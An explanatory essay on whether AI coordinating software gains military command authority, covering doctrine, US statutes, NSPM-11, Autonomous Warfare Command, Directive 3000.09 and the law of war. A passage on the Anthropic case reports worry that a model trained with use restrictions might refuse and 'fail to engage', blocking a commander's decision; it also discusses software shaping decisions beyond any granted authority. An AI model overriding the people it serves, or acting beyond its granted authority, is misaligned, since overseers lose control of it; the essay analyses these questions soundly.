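# Command authority in AI-coordinated military systems: what connection and recommendation do and do not confer

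## What command authority is and what coordinating software does

Command authority is the lawful power to give orders to military forces. A designated person holds it and delegates parts of it to subordinates. The commander's staff traditionally collected reports, plotted them on a map and worked out which unit could deal with what, but software now does a growing share of this work. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched one called Agent Network. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026), its AI agents (programs that pursue a goal without instructions for every step) will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

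Displaying an option on a screen is very different from giving an order. Whether software that does this still gains some authority to command, or to choose what a force attacks, depends a good deal on what "authority" means.

### Command, control and delegation

The US Department of Defense defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces assigned to that commander for a mission. The definition, reproduced in *Command and Control* by NIST, the US standards agency, has a second sentence that lists the means: personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Software belongs on that list. Richard and colleagues note that the definition leaves open who or what performs each function, so analysts can describe a machine taking over a job without first settling whether doctrine allows it. That seems right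 about functions, but it doesn't extend to the authority itself, which the first sentence gives to a commander.

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine manual for officers, gives a fuller account of command, which it defines as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". Command goes to an individual, never to an institution or a group, and it has five elements. Three are things the commander has, namely responsibility (the duty to get the job done properly), authority (the right and power to judge, act or command) and accountability (having to answer for the outcome). The other two, making decisions and leading, are things the commander does.

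Accountability demands the most of a commander because it covers events that the commander neither caused nor knew about. A US raid in Yemen in 2017 resulted in the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and between four and twelve civilian casualties. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the raid. The Australian manual uses his testimony as its model of how a commander should behave.

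Control is narrower than command. It means directing and adjusting how subordinates carry out an order, within limits that command sets. Definitions differ on whether control is an authority or an activity. The Australian Defence Force treats it as authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by US Army researchers, defines it as the activity of monitoring and influencing action through direction, feedback, information and communication. Under the US paper's definition, software can already do quite a lot of controlling, since computers routinely compare reports with a plan and pass messages. Under the Australian definition, software can do the work of control for an officer, but the authority stays with the officer.

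Delegation is the explicit grant of part of one's authority to a named holder, within stated limits. Australian commanders must make the grant unambiguous, define how much authority it carries and fix the time at which it takes effect, and they remain accountable for what the other person does with it. They also hand out operational authority in grades. These are four of the six:

| Grade | Set missions | Set tasks | Use parts of a unit separately | Direct forces in a task already set |
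|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tactical command | Yes, in line with the mission from above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operational control | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tactical control | No | No | No | Yes |

Tactical control covers local and usually brief direction of movement. Its holder can direct a unit towards an objective that somebody else assigned, but cannot assign a new one. An officer has tactical control because a commander granted it. A program that sends a vehicle to a map reference appears to do much the same thing as that officer, but its ability to send the message is not evidence that a commander granted it tactical control.

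Commanders also differ in how much they spell out. Under mission command, the commander states the purpose of an operation, its broad method and the end state, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to choose the means. When the plan stops fitting the situation, subordinates must act on the commander's intent without waiting for new orders. Prescriptive command, at the other end of the scale, relies on detailed orders and strict compliance. In practice, commanders mix the two. In 1918 Lieutenant General John Monash wanted tanks to open the attack on the French village of Hamel, while his subordinates preferred a creeping artillery barrage with infantry in the lead. He thought either plan would work and let them use theirs. Once the fighting began, he allowed no departures from it, and his corps took the position in 93 minutes.

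*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the militaries that profess mission command. NATO has also adopted it as its command philosophy, though practice varies a lot. Under mission command, commanders state their intent and deliberately leave subordinates to judge how to achieve it. This matters here because software that generates plans also works out part of the method.

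None of these definitions is law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series* describes American joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount. Statutes and the law of war underlie the doctrine.

### One report, from sensor to strike

Two more terms describe what the software does. Fusion means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. Task routing means choosing which unit or machine receives a task and sending it there. People did both before computers could. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, radar reports went to a filter room, where staff resolved conflicts between them. Operations staff added the sightings of ground observers and the positions of friendly aircraft, then assigned each incoming formation to a sector controller, who guided fighters to meet it. The German radars were better, but the Australian Defence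 Force credits the British advantage to this system. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, was accountable for the whole system.

A modern version starts in much the same way. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined strike in which satellite images reveal concealed vehicles, an intercept picks up enemy commanders talking, and nearby civilians post about unusual military movement. Forces divide the later steps differently, and their orders determine exactly what needs permission, but the outline is fairly common.

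In sensing, the software stores records such as an image, a transcript, or a time and place. Someone has already decided where the sensors should look, so nobody approves each record. Some designs would extend that standing permission. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, the software that maintains a naval task group's shared picture chooses which radar, aircraft or acoustic sensor to query next, based on its own estimate of where the gaps are.

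**Fusion** combines the separate reports into one estimate, such as the location of a vehicle formation with a given level of confidence. The estimate appears on the common operating picture, the shared display of the situation, without anyone's approval. It may well be wrong, since late reports, enemy deception and misreporting can all corrupt the display, and commanders make crucial decisions from it. Hepworth and colleagues class a system that stops here as purely descriptive. Such a system influences the commander, as any information would, but recommends nothing.

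**Nomination** means putting something forward as a possible target. In the memo's example, the software gives analysts a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of likely civilian harm for each entry. The software needs no new permission to produce the list. Before an entry goes further, a targeting analyst must select it and ask for ways to strike it. The analyst cannot order the attack, but an entry the analyst passes over may never reach someone with the authority to order one.

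To match a task to a unit, the software pairs available platforms with suitable munitions and searches for the pairings that put civilians and friendly forces at the least risk. Choosing a unit is half of task routing, and the calculation itself needs no approval. It can also run without a request, as in the force-allocation system Richard and colleagues describe, which tracks units across a whole theatre and proposes new assignments to the commander.

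**Display of options.** The software displays a few courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. McDowell and colleagues describe a hypothetical future system used by a fictional Major Mahomes, whose advance meets jamming and rocket fire. The software shows him three alternatives ranked by expected success, and he spends his time on the first two. In the memo's example, the options change midway. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for plans that use only forces already in position, and the munition those forces have available has a larger blast radius.

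**Approval** must come from someone with engagement authority, which is permission to order an attack on a particular target or class of targets. Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, where and how military personnel may use force. The authorising commander, with a military lawyer and the officer handling the target, weighs the chance of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians. The software supplies the estimate they weigh. It may also run a permission check, which tests whether an authorised person has approved the action. Because engagement authority can cover a class of targets, a commander can also grant it in advance, so that a subordinate who meets such a target does not have to ask higher command for approval.

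**Tasking.** The software sends the task to an edge node, which is a forward unit, vehicle, drone or sensor that can receive tasks over the network. The software produces the message, but the order is the commander's. A crew that receives a strange order can query it. With a drone, there may be no one to notice that an order is strange, so more depends on the approval given before the order is sent, and on whether the system waits for a person's approval (a human in the loop) or acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human on the loop).

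**Assessment.** Sensors observe the target again, and the software estimates what the strike did. That estimate enters the picture as another report. If the vehicles seem intact, the software may nominate them again. A second attack needs engagement authority, as the first did, unless the original approval covers it.

### Reaching a unit, advising it and ordering it

Because one network can carry all this traffic, it is easy to confuse the ability to reach a unit with the authority to command it. Military organisations dealt with this confusion long before AI. The Australian Defence Force separates command channels from staff channels, which carry planning information and status reports, and from technical channels, which serve specialist functions such as running the network. A network control centre may be in contact with every unit in the force without commanding any of them. An officer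 whose commander has authorised direct liaison may arrange matters with another headquarters, but the manual calls this "a coordination relationship not an authority through which command may be exercised". Army gunships supporting a brigade at a river crossing take requests directly from the brigade but remain under their parent formation.

Advice can be forceful without becoming command. The strongest kind in the Australian manual is technical advisory control, in which the specialist authority for a capability advises a commander on using it within its operating limits. The commander may not modify this advice but may reject some or all of it. Rejecting it is not disobedience, but the commander must document the reasons and answer for the consequences, which may include losing the service. The manual mentions no requirement to justify accepting the advice, so the procedure favors acceptance.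 A force that made its officers explain every departure from a program's top-ranked option would create the same bias without giving the program any authority.

The question about coordinating software therefore takes two forms. The first concerns formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and asks whether an instruction could bind a soldier simply because it came from the software. The Australian Defence Force rules this out. Its manual treats technology as a tool, "neither responsible nor accountable for its outputs", so the software lacks two of the five elements of command. This is partly a matter of definition, since the manual defines command as something people do.

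The other form concerns real authority, meaning effective influence over what is decided, regardless of who holds the right to decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Richard and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent that chooses its own sources acquires decision rights, because its choice determines what the commander has to reason with. Nobody granted the agent any rights, so the term is wrong, but the influence they describe is plausible. Neither group measured it. An obvious objection is that human staff have always filtered information and drafted shortlists, and the Australian manual tells them to. But those staff hold authority that their commander delegated, and they can answer for how they used it.

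Major Mahomes refines the second plan with the software's help and then gives the order himself, so the decision is formally his. How much he controls it in practice depends on details the story leaves out, such as how long he would have needed to develop a plan the software hadn't listed.

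## What law and doctrine say about who can hold authority

A real officer in Major Mahomes's position may give orders because a superior granted that right, and the superior's own right came from higher up. In the United States, this authority comes from the President, whom the Constitution makes commander in chief. Congress wrote the top of this chain of command into law in 1986. Its members weren't thinking about software, but their wording largely settles who can be part of the chain.

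### The statutory chain of command

Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, and then to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters, such as US Central Command, that runs operations with forces from several services. The services organise, train and equip those forces and then provide them to the combatant commands, according to a Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*.

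A unit comes under a combatant commander by assignment. The Secretary directs the services to assign particular forces to a command, and only the Secretary can authorise a transfer to another, under procedures the President has approved. Suppose a new network lets Indo-Pacific Command send tasks to a drone squadron assigned to Central Command. Indo-Pacific Command would still have no authority over the squadron unless the Secretary transferred it or directed otherwise.

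Under Section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President may assign "an officer" as a combatant commander, normally one who has qualified as a specialist in joint work and has served a full tour as a general or admiral in a joint assignment. The President can waive these qualification and experience requirements, but only "in the case of an officer", so the waiver can't be used to appoint a civilian, a sergeant or a computer program.

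A combatant commander's powers include giving authoritative direction to subordinate commands, organising and employing forces, and suspending subordinates from duty. Under the statute, the commander can also assign command functions to "subordinate commanders", who are responsible to the combatant commander. The statute lists staff officers separately, as people who assist. A newer version of the section, the U.S. Code's *Commanders of combatant commands*, also deals with a President removing a combatant commander early. Suspension and removal hold a person to account, but they make little sense for a program, because an administrator who switches one off is not disciplining it.

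The statute is less specific about command below the combatant commanders. They prescribe the chain of command inside their own commands, and the chapter defines the kinds of command but not "commander". It would be a strained reading to find room for software in this wording, since subordinate commanders must answer to the one above them, though anyone looking for such room would probably start there. At the top, the chain runs as described "unless otherwise directed by the President". A President could therefore change the route an order takes, but the rule that an officer holds the post at the end of that route would still apply.

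The closest human comparison to coordinating software is the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer. The President may direct that communications with combatant commanders go through the Chairman, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes the Chairman as an intermediary who transmits orders. The Chairman also gathers information from the commanders about their needs, evaluates and integrates it, and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Defense. The office therefore combines relaying, something like fusion, and advice. The Secretary can also assign the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but Congress specified that this assignment "does not confer any command authority on the Chairman".

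American law already distinguishes relaying messages and making recommendations from commanding, even when the person who relays and recommends outranks everyone who receives the message. The recommendations of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can still have considerable influence.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced "the creation of Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom", at his own direction, according to Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants a four-star headquarters that will spread drones and robotic systems across the whole force. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported the same speech as the announcement of a plan, with the command itself a year away. MeriTalk's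 account is more accurate as a matter of law.

Section 161 of the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands* chapter gives the President the power to establish combatant commands, through the Secretary and with the Chairman's advice. The President must then notify and brief Congress within 60 days, except during hostilities or when hostilities are imminent. President Trump used this power in December 2018, when he signed a memorandum that established Space Command and moved space responsibilities to it from Strategic Command. He also told the Secretary to recommend officers for nomination and Senate confirmation as its commander and deputy commander.

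AutoWarCom may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorization. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with section 161 or the Space Command memorandum. The likely explanation is that Hegseth wants a command with "service-like authorities", meaning control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. Congress has legislated for unusual commands before, giving the special operations and cyber commands their own sections in the same chapter. A Senate committee had approved a 2027 defence policy bill that proposed such a command, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, but the bill was still pending in October and the House would also have to agree.

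As of early December 2026, AutoWarCom has an approved mission and a timetable, but no commander. The timetable is in a memorandum of 30 November that Vincent obtained. Its authors are Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to set the command up:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the joint force; direct the services on career fields for robotics |
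| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on acquisition and service-like authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

If Congress doesn't legislate, West and Strasiser wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". "Available" limits this to powers the Secretary has, and section 161 gives the power to establish a combatant command to the President. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the start-up funds were to come from a budget reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt.

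None of these steps involves connecting machines. Even if engineers put every American military drone on one network by next October, there would be no AutoWarCom and no new commander for those drones unless the President established the command. The President could also establish it before any two of its systems can exchange data. Running the project doesn't confer command either. Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer, an enlisted rank, so under section 164 he couldn't take the top post. But he and West report directly to Hegseth and are well placed to shape what the future commander will have to work with.

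### NSPM-11 and a vendor's power to disable a system

The 1986 statute does not mention AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. A program is not an individual in any ordinary sense, so this definition is the clearest indication in the American texts that the links in that chain have to be people.

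The memorandum defines the term, but no clause prohibits a commander from delegating authority to software. The term appears in the statement of purpose and in an order to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The President also ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

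The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower than the administration's summary suggests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises to "preserve clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but not targeting. A commander who orders a bad strike on a program's recommendation will have to answer for it under other rules.

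The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Critics doubt the value of this arrangement. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy lip service. The memorandum's last section gives the critics some support, since it says that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. But presidential directives routinely include such a clause, so it isn't evidence of particular bad faith here.

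NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor outside the chain of command could otherwise stop a lawful order from taking effect by switching off the system remotely. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

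Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was already in court over a related question. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company had refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded "all lawful use". Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. In August, a federal court in California set aside a designation made under one statute, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under another.

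Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court had not ruled by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably take the case.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model. How much control the company would have after delivery is less clear. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could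 manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use, and the court relied on the company's training of the model and the possibility of updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". His remark confuses constraining a commander with exercising command. A model that refuses a task can prevent a commander from carrying out a decision, but neither the model nor its maker has ordered anyone to do anything. The judges were assessing a supplier's power to constrain, and in their reported reasoning they did not treat that power as command.

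### Duties under the law of war

American statutes determine who may order American forces to attack, while the law of war limits how anyone may attack. Its main text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that most American allies have ratified but the United States has only signed. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and they must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

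The duties in Article 57 apply to whoever plans or decides on an attack, regardless of rank or permission. A lieutenant who decides on an attack without engagement authority has the same duties as a general who has it, so the article isn't a source of authority. It is awkward to apply when software has done much of the planning and deciding. The officer who approves the strike clearly decides on it, and the analysts who set the software's thresholds or chose which entries to send forward may well count as planning it. The article also requires that an attack be stopped if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, but it doesn't specify who must stop it. The sensible reading is that the duty falls on anyone able to do so.

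Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a matter of judgment, so courts need a standard for reviewing it. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set one in 2003 in the case of General Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable-commander standard. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it similarly declared that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time.

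If a program estimates that a strike will kill two civilians and it kills nine, a court applying this standard wouldn't convict the commander simply because the estimate was wrong. It would consider whether relying on the estimate was reasonable, including whether the program had been accurate before, whether anyone had warned the commander that it tended to miss people indoors, and whether there was time to look at the images. The program's output is part of the information available to the commander, and the court judges what the commander did with it. Commanders don't have to produce the estimate personally, just as they didn't have to when staff officers did the arithmetic.

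Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing crimes or were about to, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those responsible. Judges look for effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish. A formal appointment is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that control.

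The Yugoslavia tribunal applied this test in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, and the outcome is relevant to coordinating software. In 1998 it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who had run the camp in practice, without requiring proof that he had been formally appointed. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces in the area, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he had command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution argued on appeal that substantial influence should be enough, but the appeal judges disagreed in 2001. Under international criminal law, a person can therefore be a commander without a formal appointment, but coordinating forces and influencing people don't make someone a commander.

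The doctrine has a gap for software because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a program can't commit one. If a faulty program leads to civilian deaths and nobody involved had a guilty state of mind, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors could still charge the commander for his or her own decision to attack if that decision was itself criminal. Professional accountability reaches further than criminal law, as General Votel accepted after the Yemen raid, so an error that no court would punish can still end a commander's career.

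### Whether software could hold authority

The argument that software cannot hold command authority is fairly strong, though limited. In the American system, command authority comes from a grant, and the people who can receive one are officers, subordinate commanders and "individuals". Neither the statute nor the public text of NSPM-11 grants command authority to a program, and a program doesn't acquire it by being connected to a network or by giving good advice. So a soldier doesn't have to obey an instruction merely because software produced it, but does have to obey if a person with authority adopted the instruction or ordered the unit in advance to follow such instructions.

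The texts give less support to the stronger claim that software cannot hold command authority. Sections 161 to 164 and the public part of NSPM-11 don't expressly ban delegating authority to software, and Article 57 doesn't mention machines. One could argue that the drafters of 1977 and 1986 never considered the possibility, so their silence leaves it open. Most readers of section 164 would disagree, at least about the top of the chain, because a power that exists only by grant doesn't exist until someone grants it, and the rule about officers excludes everyone else. But these limits depend on particular texts. Congress could amend the statute, and a later President could replace the memorandum, as NSPM-11 replaced its predecessor.

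In practice, a commander can leave many decisions to software without delegating authority to it. For example, under an order to send the nearest available drone to inspect any vehicle that crosses a certain line, the software picks the drone, the vehicle and the moment, but legally it is carrying out the commander's order. The legal description is much the same for an order to attack a class of targets, subject to the weapons policy in Directive 3000.09 and the joint targeting doctrine of 2026. The broader the order, the more decisions are left to the software. A lawyer could truthfully say that the software never received any authority, even if the commander knew almost nothing about the individual targets.

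A duty that rests with a person doesn't show that the person decided. Two officers with the same engagement authority could approve the same recommendation, one after spending twenty minutes checking the images and asking about a building next door, the other after ten seconds. Article 57 binds them equally, the chain of command is intact in both cases, and the record may show two identical approvals. An investigator applying the reasonable-commander standard might well tell them apart, but probably only if something went wrong and the system had kept good logs.

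Accountability is even weaker evidence of who decided. Commanders answer even for events they neither caused nor knew about, so a commander's accountability for a strike doesn't prove that the commander decided on it.

Legal texts establish who may give an order, who must answer for it, and which steps an officer may not skip. They also affect behaviour, since people who expect to answer for a strike have a reason to check it. Finding out how carefully they check requires records of how long approvals took, how often officers rejected a recommendation, and what they could see when they approved one.

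Congress foresaw one way that authority on paper can fall short of command in practice. Section 164 requires combatant commanders to inform the Secretary promptly if they consider their authority, direction or control over assigned forces insufficient to command effectively. Because the rule concerns forces, a commander who has every power the statute lists and whose forces obey at once may have nothing to report, even if nobody at headquarters can explain where the software's options came from.

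## How official texts define a human in the loop and on the loop

Military officials often respond to worries about officers approving options they can't explain by saying that a human is "in the loop". The phrase usually means the system waits for a person's approval, whereas a human "on the loop" watches the system act and can stop it. The main American policy on autonomous weapons uses neither phrase.

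That policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, which is different from who approves the attack.

### Three kinds of weapon in Directive 3000.09

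A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is the directive's closest equivalent to a human on the loop, and the directive still classes it as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

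Selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks; a model of tank is too broad to count. A commander can therefore authorise attacks on a whole class of targets without selecting any of them. If a commander authorises attacks on every enemy tank of one model in a valley, and a drone then finds and hits them one by one, each attack has the commander's permission, but the drone is an autonomous weapon because no operator selected those tanks.

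Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets, but the department doesn't define that control or set a minimum amount of checking, so an operator who immediately accepts the software's suggestion has still selected the target.

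The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend, probably because of "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without help after launch. Such a missile may lock on to the wrong vehicle, but it still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew relies on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the crew selected. If the crew fired the same missile into an area where they merely expected to find enemy vehicles, it would be hard to call it semi-autonomous.

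The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted when the directive came out, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 version uses only "an operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't let a program fill the role.

### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

Under the directive's general standard, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the standard includes commanders, the judgment can come from someone far from the weapon, hours before it fires. The standard covers the use of force as a whole and doesn't mention individual shots. The glossary doesn't define "appropriate".

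Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that its drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". He takes "appropriate judgment" to mean that a person makes an informed decision before force is used, so that someone is accountable and the attack complies with the law.

Horowitz's main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. A person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the gun engages them faster than any human could and nobody approves the individual engagements. Horowitz still finds human judgment at two levels: a commander authorised using the gun to protect the ship, and an operator chose to turn on the automatic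 mode.

Horowitz applies the same reasoning to weapons that don't exist yet. The Air Force is developing drone aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot oversees their use of force. He imagines a later generation with authority to identify enemy bombers and launch missiles at them autonomously during a mission. The commander who authorised the mission would be accountable. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which he expects to need a large degree of human oversight because it would meet a much wider variety of targets and situations.

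Horowitz wants the US military to adopt autonomous weapons faster, and he thinks belief in a rule that doesn't exist is slowing it down. His advocacy is a reason to read him carefully, but he is right that no clause requires a person to approve each engagement. If one did, it would be odd for the department to define operator-supervised autonomous weapons and exempt some of them from extra review. Whether a commander's decision at the start of a mission is enough judgment is a separate question, and campaigners for "meaningful human control" of weapons think it isn't. The US government has opposed that phrase. Horowitz says this is because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet.

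The directive limits what a weapon may do after a person has activated it. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has exceeded those limits must therefore stop if the operator doesn't respond, but one still within them doesn't have to.

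### Which weapons avoid senior review

Most autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials, in addition to the checks that every weapon goes through. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before forces can use it, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups:

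- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed ships, again firing only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for instance) against equipment

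Of the weapons that skip the senior review, only the semi-autonomous group does so because a human selects the target, and the operator may still leave the timing of the shot to software. The Phalanx is exempt because it is defensive. An operator-supervised weapon built to target enemy soldiers would need both approvals, however attentive its supervisor.

The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress's defence policy act for 2026 includes a section on these waivers, titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

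The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon believed it did, while some advocacy groups suspected the department was secretly stockpiling autonomous weapons.

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and, more generally, autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Whether it covers software that only recommends targets therefore depends largely on where that software runs.

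If engineers build a target-recognition program into an armed drone, and the program points out vehicles to an operator who selects one, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and the directive applies. Under the directive, trained operators must be able to understand the interface, which should show which actions they perform and which the system performs. The relevant personnel must also be able to audit the technology and its data sources. If the same program runs at a headquarters and sends a ranked list to officers who can choose among aircraft, artillery and missiles, it probably isn't a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply. The boundary is arguable, since the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary. But on a plain reading, the directive doesn't cover most of the decision-support systems that Rosen and Anderson-Samways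 describe.

This result is strange because a headquarters program can influence hundreds of attacks, many more than a program inside one drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS acknowledges that this would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which suggests that the present one doesn't cover such software.

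The directive reproduces the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020, and their wording covers the department's AI in general, including headquarters software. Personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. The principles place this duty on people and give little guidance on how many options a program should display, whether it may rank them, or how long an officer should spend on them.

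DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in June 2026 how a revised directive would protect against the risks of adopting autonomous weapons. He asked the same about the risks of using targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems.

A rule under negotiation at the United Nations dealt directly with recommendations. A draft agreement required a person to check certain military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats removed this provision in Geneva in early September, and countries were due to meet again in November to discuss whether to open formal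 negotiations. The deleted provision would have come closer to a human-in-the-loop requirement than anything in Directive 3000.09, because it applied when a person decides whether to attack a target that a machine has identified.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military's joint targeting doctrine sets out procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders know about the revision from Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it. NDTV republished their report in June.

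A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

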